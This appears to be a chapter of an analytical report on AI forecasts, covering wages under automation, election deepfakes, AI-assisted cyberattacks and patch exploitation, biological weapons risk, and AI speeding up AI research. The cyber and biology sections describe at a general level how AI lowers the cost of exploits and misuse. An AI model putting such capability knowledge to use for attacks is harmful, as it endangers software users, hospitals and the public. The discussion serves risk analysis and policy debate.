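Simon expected people to stay employed because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that everyone gains if each producer does what they are relatively best at. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine is far better at both, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only a fifth of a report. If the machine's owner trades one report for each meal, the person gets five reports for an hour's cooking instead of writing one, and the owner gives up one report per meal instead of two. As long as machine time is limited and relative abilities differ, both sides can gain from some trade like this, however good the machine is.

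The pay is another matter. Nobody will give the person more for a meal than it costs to have a machine cook it, so

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of machine time × (person's output per hour ÷ machine's output per hour).

For cooking, the ratio is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. If machine time costs $100 an hour, because machines are scarce and their owners have other profitable uses for them, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If machine time costs $1 an hour, she can earn at most 10 cents an hour.

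An hour's cooking at ten cents still buys five meals, because a meal now costs two cents (ignoring the ingredients). But she may not be able to afford the things that machines don't make cheaper. If a room costs $10 a day, she would need 100 hours to earn one day's rent. Rents may even go up, since the owners of the machines also want land and electricity. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that there is useful work she can do, but not that it pays enough to live on. Even that work may go undone if hiring and supervising her costs more than ten cents an hour, or if a minimum wage makes it illegal to hire her at that rate.

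### Horses and tractors

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses in the United States. In the nineteenth century railways took over long-distance haulage, but they created more work for horses than they removed, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules on US farms was still growing in 1910 and peaked at more than 26 million later that decade. Then lorries and tractors took over the short trips and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

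Horses in 1950 presumably still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, but that work was worth less than their feed and the land it grew on, so farmers stopped breeding them. More than a century earlier, Ricardo's farmer had replaced men with horses for much the same reason.

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that human labour would lose its importance in production, as the horse had in farming. He thought lower wages would only delay this, just as giving horses less oats could only have delayed their replacement by tractors. His comparison is useful mainly as a warning against relying on track records. Horses had more work than ever in 1900, after a century of steam power, but only because steam engines had left them essential tasks.

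Unlike horses, people own assets, so some of the income from machines will go to them. How much this helps depends on how those assets are distributed. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 percent of household wealth and receive roughly an eighth of all income before taxes and benefits. If all income came from assets, and households received it in proportion to their wealth, total income would have to grow about fivefold for the poorer half to receive as much as they do now.

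People can also vote to tax the machines' owners, though voters may lose political influence as their work loses its value. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and Axios wrote that it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. At that rate, the tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if this revenue reached about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy today. A country that wanted to replace most people's wages would need a much higher rate or a much broader tax.

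Finally, people are consumers, and they sometimes want a person to do the work, as with a priest, a nanny or a football team. Horses never created this kind of demand for each other's work. If the owners of machines always spend 5 percent of their income on such services, workers always get at least that much, and that amount grows with the economy. Nobody knows whether the right figure is 5 percent or 50, or whether the preference will last once people have grown up with machines that are better company. The more common argument, that firms would lose too much by putting their own customers out of work, is weaker because a single firm loses very little when its own former staff stop buying its products, and firms can sell to the owners of machines, or to each other, instead.

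### What happens to wages at the last task

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models how wages change as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do every task that people can do. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that advancing technology lets machines do increasingly complex ones. The economy needs both simple and complex tasks, so the tasks that still require people can limit total output.

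A much simpler example gives the same basic result as their model. Suppose each unit of output needs one unit of each of ten tasks, and there are 100 workers. A worker can do one unit of any task in a day, and so can a machine if the task can be automated. The wage is the output that would be lost if one worker stayed at home.

| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Output per day | Daily wage |
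|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 100 | 16.7 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.10 |

When machines can do four of the ten tasks, workers concentrate on the other six, and output and wages rise. If machines can do six tasks but there are still only 100 machines, there are too few to do all the work in those tasks. Some people then do the same tasks as machines and earn only what a firm pays to use a machine. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can fall well before full automation if machines become able to do new tasks faster than firms can build machines.

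When 1,000 machines can do nine of the ten tasks, workers are the only bottleneck, and they earn ten times as much as at the start. Amodei described this situation in May 2026, when he said that the last 10 percent of a job expands to fill everyone's time. Once machines can also do the tenth task, output rises by another 10 percent, and the wage falls by 90 percent. Someone who had watched wages rise until then would have had no reason to expect the fall.

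Korinek and Suh show that if task complexity has no limit, and enough of the economy's work is in the most complex tasks, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who worked out the theory of new tasks with Daron Acemoglu, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from the rest, which he calls supplementary. In his model, computers take over all of the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

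In the last row of the table, one machine can replace one worker and adds 0.1 to output, so a worker also earns 0.1, however many machines there are. With 9,900 machines, output is 1,000 and the 100 workers together receive 10, or 1 percent. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of GDP also falls towards zero, but wages don't. He finds that average wages are higher than in an economy without the machines. People could always ignore the machines and trade with each other, so as a group they can't end up with less than they would have produced without them.

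That promise is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only average wages, and the baseline is a world without AI rather than the peak just before the last task is automated. The wages of a surgeon who is well paid because few people can operate could fall much further than a cleaner's. The promise also depends on people still having the means to produce things for each other. If the owners of machines outbid them for land and energy, they can't go back to their old way of living, just as the weavers couldn't. Korinek and Suh also find that resources in fixed supply may deepen the fall in wages.

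Fortune (2026) presented Restrepo's paper optimistically, reporting that most human work isn't important enough to automate. But if a job survives because its work is worth less than the computer time needed to do it, the job can't pay more than that computer time is worth.

### Who gets the new tasks?

People have kept inventing new work for other people to do, so economies have rarely come close to running out of it. Earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. Power looms made factories necessary but couldn't keep their accounts, so factories had to hire people to do that. A general AI system might be able to learn a new job as soon as the job exists. Any long-range forecast therefore depends most on whether AI will also take the new tasks.

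The YouGov survey suggests that people are getting at least some of the new tasks for now, but one of its examples of a new job was labelling data for AI, which AI might also learn to do. Stanford's researchers also track capital's share of national income, which should approach 100 percent if machines replace labour altogether. That share is rising, but the rise began long before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about new tasks.

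As long as AI leaves a good part of the work to people, forecasters risk repeating the old mistake. A forecaster might reason that half of junior analysts will be unemployed because AI can do half of their tasks, but this leaves out cheaper services, new tasks and the slow pace at which firms reorganise. Forecasts about radiologists are a recent example of this mistake. Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent would require unemployment to rise by about six percentage points between July 2026 and May 2030. Such a rise is possible, since unemployment rose by about five points in the two years after the end of 2007, but a financial crisis caused that increase. Without another crisis, 10 percent looks unlikely unless AI becomes able to do nearly all office work well before 2030.

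The opposite mistake is just as easy to make and may do more harm to people now leaving university. An employer pays to train a junior worker, but a rival may later hire that worker, so no single firm has much reason to keep entry-level jobs open. People who can't get a first job don't gain the experience that still protects older workers, so early job losses also make it harder for them to adjust. Official figures record these people badly, so the government may respond late. Total employment could recover fully by 2035 and still leave them behind, as happened to former factory workers in towns that competed with China.

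Full automation is different because it removes the usual offset, which is new tasks for people to move to. Ricardo saw this in an 1821 letter about machines that could do all the work. What has happened to weavers and bank tellers since then doesn't count against it, because people always had other tasks to move to. A forecaster who predicts that most people won't be able to live on their wages isn't overlooking new tasks if they expect machines to do those too. The forecast could still be wrong about the technology or the date. It could also be wrong about poverty, if people own enough of the machines or vote themselves a large enough share of what the machines produce, but the labour market won't bring that about by itself.

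## AI in election deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Companies take years to reorganise around AI, which is partly why so few people have lost their jobs to it. That delay gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can start using a new tool the day it comes out. Forecasts about elections, cyberattacks and biological weapons share one mechanism, that AI makes a harmful act cheaper or easier, but differ in what could offset it. Deceiving voters was already cheap, and software owners can use AI to fix their software, but protecting people from a new disease usually takes much longer than spreading one.

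### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, as a year of elections around the world began, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was making it worse. The Associated Press said in an analysis, quoted in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), that AI could transform American elections and "perhaps threaten democracy itself". Neither forecast included an estimate of how many votes AI would change, or where. But readers would have expected large numbers of *deepfakes*, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI.

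Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted that there would be no such flood. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they went through every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide, which contained only 78. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and told them so. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

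The most famous case was a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator could have made the same recording. The rules against such calls also predated the technology, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible for the call $6 million.

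Propagandists usually didn't need an impersonator. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, cited by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

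Kapoor and Narayanan's other explanation is that people mostly accept and share false stories that fit what they already believe, so additional fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans and persuade few others. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI. This explanation is plausible, but Kapoor and Narayanan didn't measure persuasion. Bernardi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models were already about as persuasive as people. A chatbot that argues at length with millions of voters would be a different threat from a fake video, and we can infer little about it from the low demand for fake videos.

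### What the counts miss

A database of deepfakes includes only those that somebody noticed. Another list, kept by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, though it started a few months earlier. The seven-to-one ratio probably also exaggerates the role of cheap fakes, since a crude edit is easier to catch than a good deepfake. The counts don't measure how many people saw each fake or how many changed their vote because of it.

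In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) analysed a database of incidents and found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation were deceptive. Deepfakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers, told PolitiFact that they seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up hostility between partisans. Politicians can also dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, which no database of fakes would include.

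### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 election cycle than in 2024. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026). Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The Project called its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 percent of the ads.

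The October figures work out to more than $600,000 per ad. If AI had saved $10,000 on making each ad, the saving would be less than 2 percent of what campaigns spent on showing it. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that the bottleneck for influence operations was distribution, which AI doesn't make cheaper. They seem to be right about paid advertising.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, was one of the most heavily deepfaked candidates. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-generated ads from a conservative nonprofit group that distorted his words and positions. Talarico answered with an ad that showed him walking among television sets playing the attacks and accusing his opponent's side of lying. He labeled another ad "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems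 bet it will backfire*). He won the seat. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) concludes that such ads failed, although Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use them.

The midterms are good evidence that AI ads don't overwhelm every other influence on voters. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the attacks. An effect of one percentage point could decide a close race but would be too small to detect in these results.

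Covert operations are harder to count than television ads. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). OpenAI could detect this because the operatives used its service. It would not have seen any of their activity if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

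AI also gives some voters wrong information without anyone trying to deceive them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a test in which chatbots and AI search summaries were right 92 to 95 percent of the time on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and less often in Spanish. Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. If many more do so in 2028, chatbot errors could mislead more people than deepfakes do.

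The forecasters of 2024 were right that AI makes fakes cheaper, but they overlooked that the cost of making fakes had never limited political deception much. They could have known this in advance, since people had expressed much the same fears before the 2020 election and Kapoor and Narayanan had explained that the bottleneck was distributing the fakes. That explanation doesn't apply to hacking, where a shortage of expertise did hold attackers back.

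### Can defenders use the same tools?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to compare them with what happened.

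Anthropic didn't release the model publicly but gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed as many flaws in 30 days as they would normally fix in 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Attackers and defenders do nearly the same work to find a flaw, and a defender who finds it first can remove it for good.

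Kapoor and Narayanan point to a precedent in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly a defensive technology, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their code before they release it. In Saxe's view, a skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI may have more to offer the defenders.

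Attackers may also have little use for newly discovered flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that ordinary criminals still succeed with years-old flaws because so many organisations haven't installed the fixes. In September he had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws. This is reassuring about the new technology, but it also shows that defence is weak, since a fix can exist for years without protecting everyone.

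### Why patching lags

A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Until then, it can help attackers, who can study the published code change to work out what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic writes that this used to require scarce expertise and that the best models have largely removed that obstacle. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a freely downloadable model could do it too. The model turned Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

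When attackers get faster, a hospital can become much more exposed even if its update schedule stays the same. Suppose it installs updates every 30 days. If attackers need 25 days to turn a published fix into an attack, they can exploit only fixes published in the first five days of the cycle, and the hospital's average exposure per fix is about 10 hours. If they need only one day, the average rises to 14 days, more than thirty times as long.

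Installing updates faster takes more than effort. Hospitals have to check that an update won't break a machine that patients depend on, and many small organisations have nobody to do this. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thinks AI can now find and repair flaws across the industry quickly, and that deploying the repairs is the hard part.

### A head start of a few months

How long defenders have before attackers can use equally capable AI depends largely on the progress of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers can't monitor what users do with them or withdraw them after release. A study for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), found in October that the best open-weight model had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That model,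 GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, and found a smaller gap on the short tasks, where the evidence was better. AISI measured the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that matched it, whereas Epoch looked back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for several weeks,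 so Epoch's larger figure doesn't mean that the gap has grown again. By AISI's method, Epoch's gap would be roughly five months.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In five months, defenders can find many flaws and a large technology company can install the fixes, but a water utility with equipment from 2005 may not be able to. A school without access to the closed model gets no head start of its own, though it benefits if its software suppliers have one. Developers of open models can add a little time by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

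The head start also has to be regained with each generation of models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had ever built. If the gap holds, by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. Real targets may be harder, because the simulations AISI described in July had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

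### Was the disaster forecast wrong?

A few weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been freely available in April. Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a rush that people in the industry called "Black October". The disclosures strained emergency response teams, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Lambert grew more nervous about his claim but largely stood by it. Companies were under great pressure, but public infrastructure hadn't gone down, and exchanges had suffered huge thefts long before AI could help.

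His comparison is flawed, however, because defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with the help of Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. Because people had acted on the original warning, the mild result can't show that it was wrong. As with the year-2000 bug, the repairs may have prevented serious harm or may have been largely unnecessary.

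Two months is also a short time to judge from. So far, a forecast of general collapse soon after such a model became freely available would have been wrong, and a forecast of no serious trouble would have looked bad by late October. The offset in cybersecurity is real, but large software companies get it first, and hospitals, schools and small local governments may get it too late.

### Biological weapons

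Forecasts about biological weapons begin with the same mechanism. AI could give people who intend harm knowledge that used to require years of training. These abilities also spread quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that an open model was only a few months behind leading closed ones on both biology and cyber tasks.

Sceptics reply that information is only one of the obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan list others, including obtaining materials and specialised equipment, and acquiring practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Each gives the authorities a chance to stop an attack, whether or not AI was involved.

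This makes success unlikely for any one attacker, but AI can still make a difference. Suppose an attempt has to clear four independent obstacles, with a 10 percent chance of clearing each. It succeeds once in 10,000 times. If AI raises the chance of clearing one of them to 50 percent, the attempt succeeds five times in 10,000. A sceptic who says that such attempts nearly always fail and a more worried person who says that the danger has grown fivefold can therefore both be right. They disagree mainly about how many people would try and how much damage one success would do.

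A biological attack could do very large damage because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Countermeasures are also slower than those for cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination programmes began that December. This was extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but more than 1.5 million people had died by then.

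Before a vaccine exists, people stay at home when they hear of a dangerous disease, as Ferguson's team expected in March 2020, and governments can trace and isolate cases. These responses can greatly slow an outbreak, but they are expensive and hard to keep up for a year. AI may also speed up vaccine development, though it can do less to shorten the time needed for trials, factories and clinics. Defenders therefore can't count on the advantage they have in software, where the tool that finds a problem can often help fix it the same day.

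As with other catastrophes that people have so far escaped, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety, and waiting for one is a poor way to test the forecast.

### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their later essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, which is part of their broader case that AI is a "normal technology". But he thinks AI can create dangers that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

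One objection to restricting AI is that it depends on a single barrier. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rivals catch up within months. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. To keep dangerous abilities scarce as costs fall, governments would have to control more and more developers, including many who had done nothing wrong.

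Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this includes paying people who report flaws and helping hospitals and power grids test their systems. In biology, it includes better screening of orders placed with companies that make genetic material. These measures work whether an attacker used a closed model, an open model or no model. Their main precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually dealt with that through better software and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. They also note that the US government once tried to limit the spread of encryption, which later made online banking and shopping possible.

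The usual reply is that the early internet could recover from its failures. Companies that were attacked learned from it and improved their defences. With an engineered pandemic, a single failure may be catastrophic, and there might be no chance to use what people learned. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is also permanent, as AISI points out, while a government that has been too cautious can relax its rules later.

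The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This table uses invented numbers to show how the two approaches combine over ten years.

| | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| Resilience halves the chance of success | 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
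| Restriction halves the number of attempts | 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| Both | 500 | 0.05% | 22% |

If a single success would be catastrophic, even 22 percent is far too high, so the reply is a strong argument against relying on resilience alone. It is an equally strong argument against relying on restriction alone, because one leaked or openly released model can also be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that one technical breakthrough in cheaper training could undo the whole system of restrictions. A short delay achieves very little unless somebody uses it to strengthen defences, as the makers of Firefox did. If a restriction only postpones the danger by six months in ten years, it removes about 50 of the 1,000 attempts, and the risk falls from 63 to 61 percent.

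The two sides disagree less about restricting AI than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI, not a replacement. How much restriction makes sense depends on the harm. There is little reason to restrict AI to prevent election fakes, since a ban would not stop fakes made with simpler tools. In cybersecurity, a long restriction would keep good tools from the many people who maintain software, so short delays that defenders can use seem better. The case for lasting limits is strongest in biology, because the harm may be irreversible and fewer people need the most dangerous knowledge. Even there, Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of viruses from a model could hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease.

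Someone also has to pay for resilience. Firefox's makers protect their own product when they repair it, but no company earns much by preparing for a pandemic that may never come. Governments would have to fund most of that work and coordinate many agencies over many years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well, and call its record on resilience so far underwhelming.

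## AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the work of building AI, which is one reason to expect faster progress. In 2026, defenders had about five months to prepare for each new level of hacking ability before anyone could download a model that had it. If AI improves twice as fast, they will face twice as much change in the same five months.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965, and *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) summarises it. A machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow once such a machine existed.

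AI can speed up AI research, but that doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Each discovery may make the next one harder, researchers need scarce computing power to test their ideas, some experiments are slow, and AI still does parts of research badly. Feedback alone proves little because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement. The paper asks the narrower question of whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. It calls this *self-sustaining acceleration* and distinguishes it from the full automation of AI research, which might not be enough to produce it.

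### When ideas get harder to find

A simple model shows why full automation might not be enough. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Suppose it equals *I*^*r*, where *I* is all the research effort so far and *r* measures the returns to research. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, its yearly research effort is proportional to its software efficiency.

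To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But after each doubling, the AI researchers also get twice as much done per year. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

The last column of the table shows what would happen if a human team of constant size did the research instead.

| *r* | Next doubling, AI researchers | Next doubling, human team |
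|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 4 times as long |
| 1 | equally long | 2 times as long |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.41 times as long |

The feedback helps at every value of *r*, but progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 0.5, three doublings take seven years. If *r* is 2, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Since that is impossible, *r* would have to fall or another limit would have to stop the process, but the model doesn't predict when.

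Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, *r* could be below 1, but there is a good chance that it is higher. In a detailed 2025 model of the process, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, 0.89 times as long at the median, and 0.6 times as long at the top. The estimates are so uncertain partly because they come from years when people did the research and computing power grew quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort.

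An *r* of 1.2 would also be hard to notice at first. After three doublings, the next would still take about 70 percent as long as the first, and ordinary variation between models could hide the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 their effects fade. AI research can pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and it can also move very fast while still below the threshold.

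### Can ideas replace computing power?

The model above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they have to share the chips they need for experiments. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. The table shows how much total research would grow if the number of chips stayed the same and both inputs were equally important to begin with.

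| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the research labour | 100 times the research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 36 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which suggests that an explosion is possible. A second model, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the best models, gave about zero, which suggests that compute would prevent one. With data on only four companies, they couldn't tell which model was right, so citing only one estimate would be misleading.

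Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to achieve even at the table's middle value, an elasticity of 1. Doubling efficiency then makes research only 1.41 times as fast, so *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1. At Davidson's median *r* of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 26 percent longer than the last.

Training time is a separate limit. If a lab needs three months to train a new model, it can't build several generations in that time, however quickly its AI produces ideas. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the fifth doubling would take only three months. Researchers could still improve the software around an existing model while they wait, but they would have to train models faster to keep up that pace.

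Neither limit is permanent, because AI companies have a strong incentive to get around both. They can buy more chips and use AI to design smaller experiments that answer the same question. Profit encouraged banks to open the branches that kept tellers employed, whereas it encourages AI companies to weaken the limits that offset the speedup. AI companies also don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise, a wait that delayed the gains from computers.

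Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper reviewed possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. The bottlenecks they considered included data, chips for training and running models, and experiments. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They also called their estimates of the model's parameters "very loose".

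### The tasks AI still does badly

Any part of the research that people still have to do limits how fast the whole can go. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

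If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and checking the results took no time, a success rate of 23 percent would let her do 1.3 times as much as without AI (1 ÷ 0.77). A rate of 46 percent would let her do 1.85 times as much, and 90 percent ten times as much. As AI steadily improves, her output can therefore rise very little for a long time and then a great deal, much like the wage of a worker who does the last task machines can't do. But if a tenth of the job still had to be done by hand, she could do at most ten times as much, even with perfect AI for everything else.

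Real researchers also do other things, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, and they probably give AI the tasks they expect it to manage. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

Code output is hard to interpret as a measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed. If someone spends half her time coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions, she could do at most twice as much of both even if AI did all her coding instantly. An eightfold increase therefore suggests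 that the proportions aren't fixed, or that much of the extra code has little value. One person who replied to Kwa gave an example of the second possibility, saying they could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. METR's *Notes* also describe a check in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

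### Anthropic's faster progress

The most direct evidence on the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

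Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

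If that guess is right, an elasticity of zero is hard to believe, since AI labour could not have raised the pace so much if chips were a strict bottleneck. But readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks.

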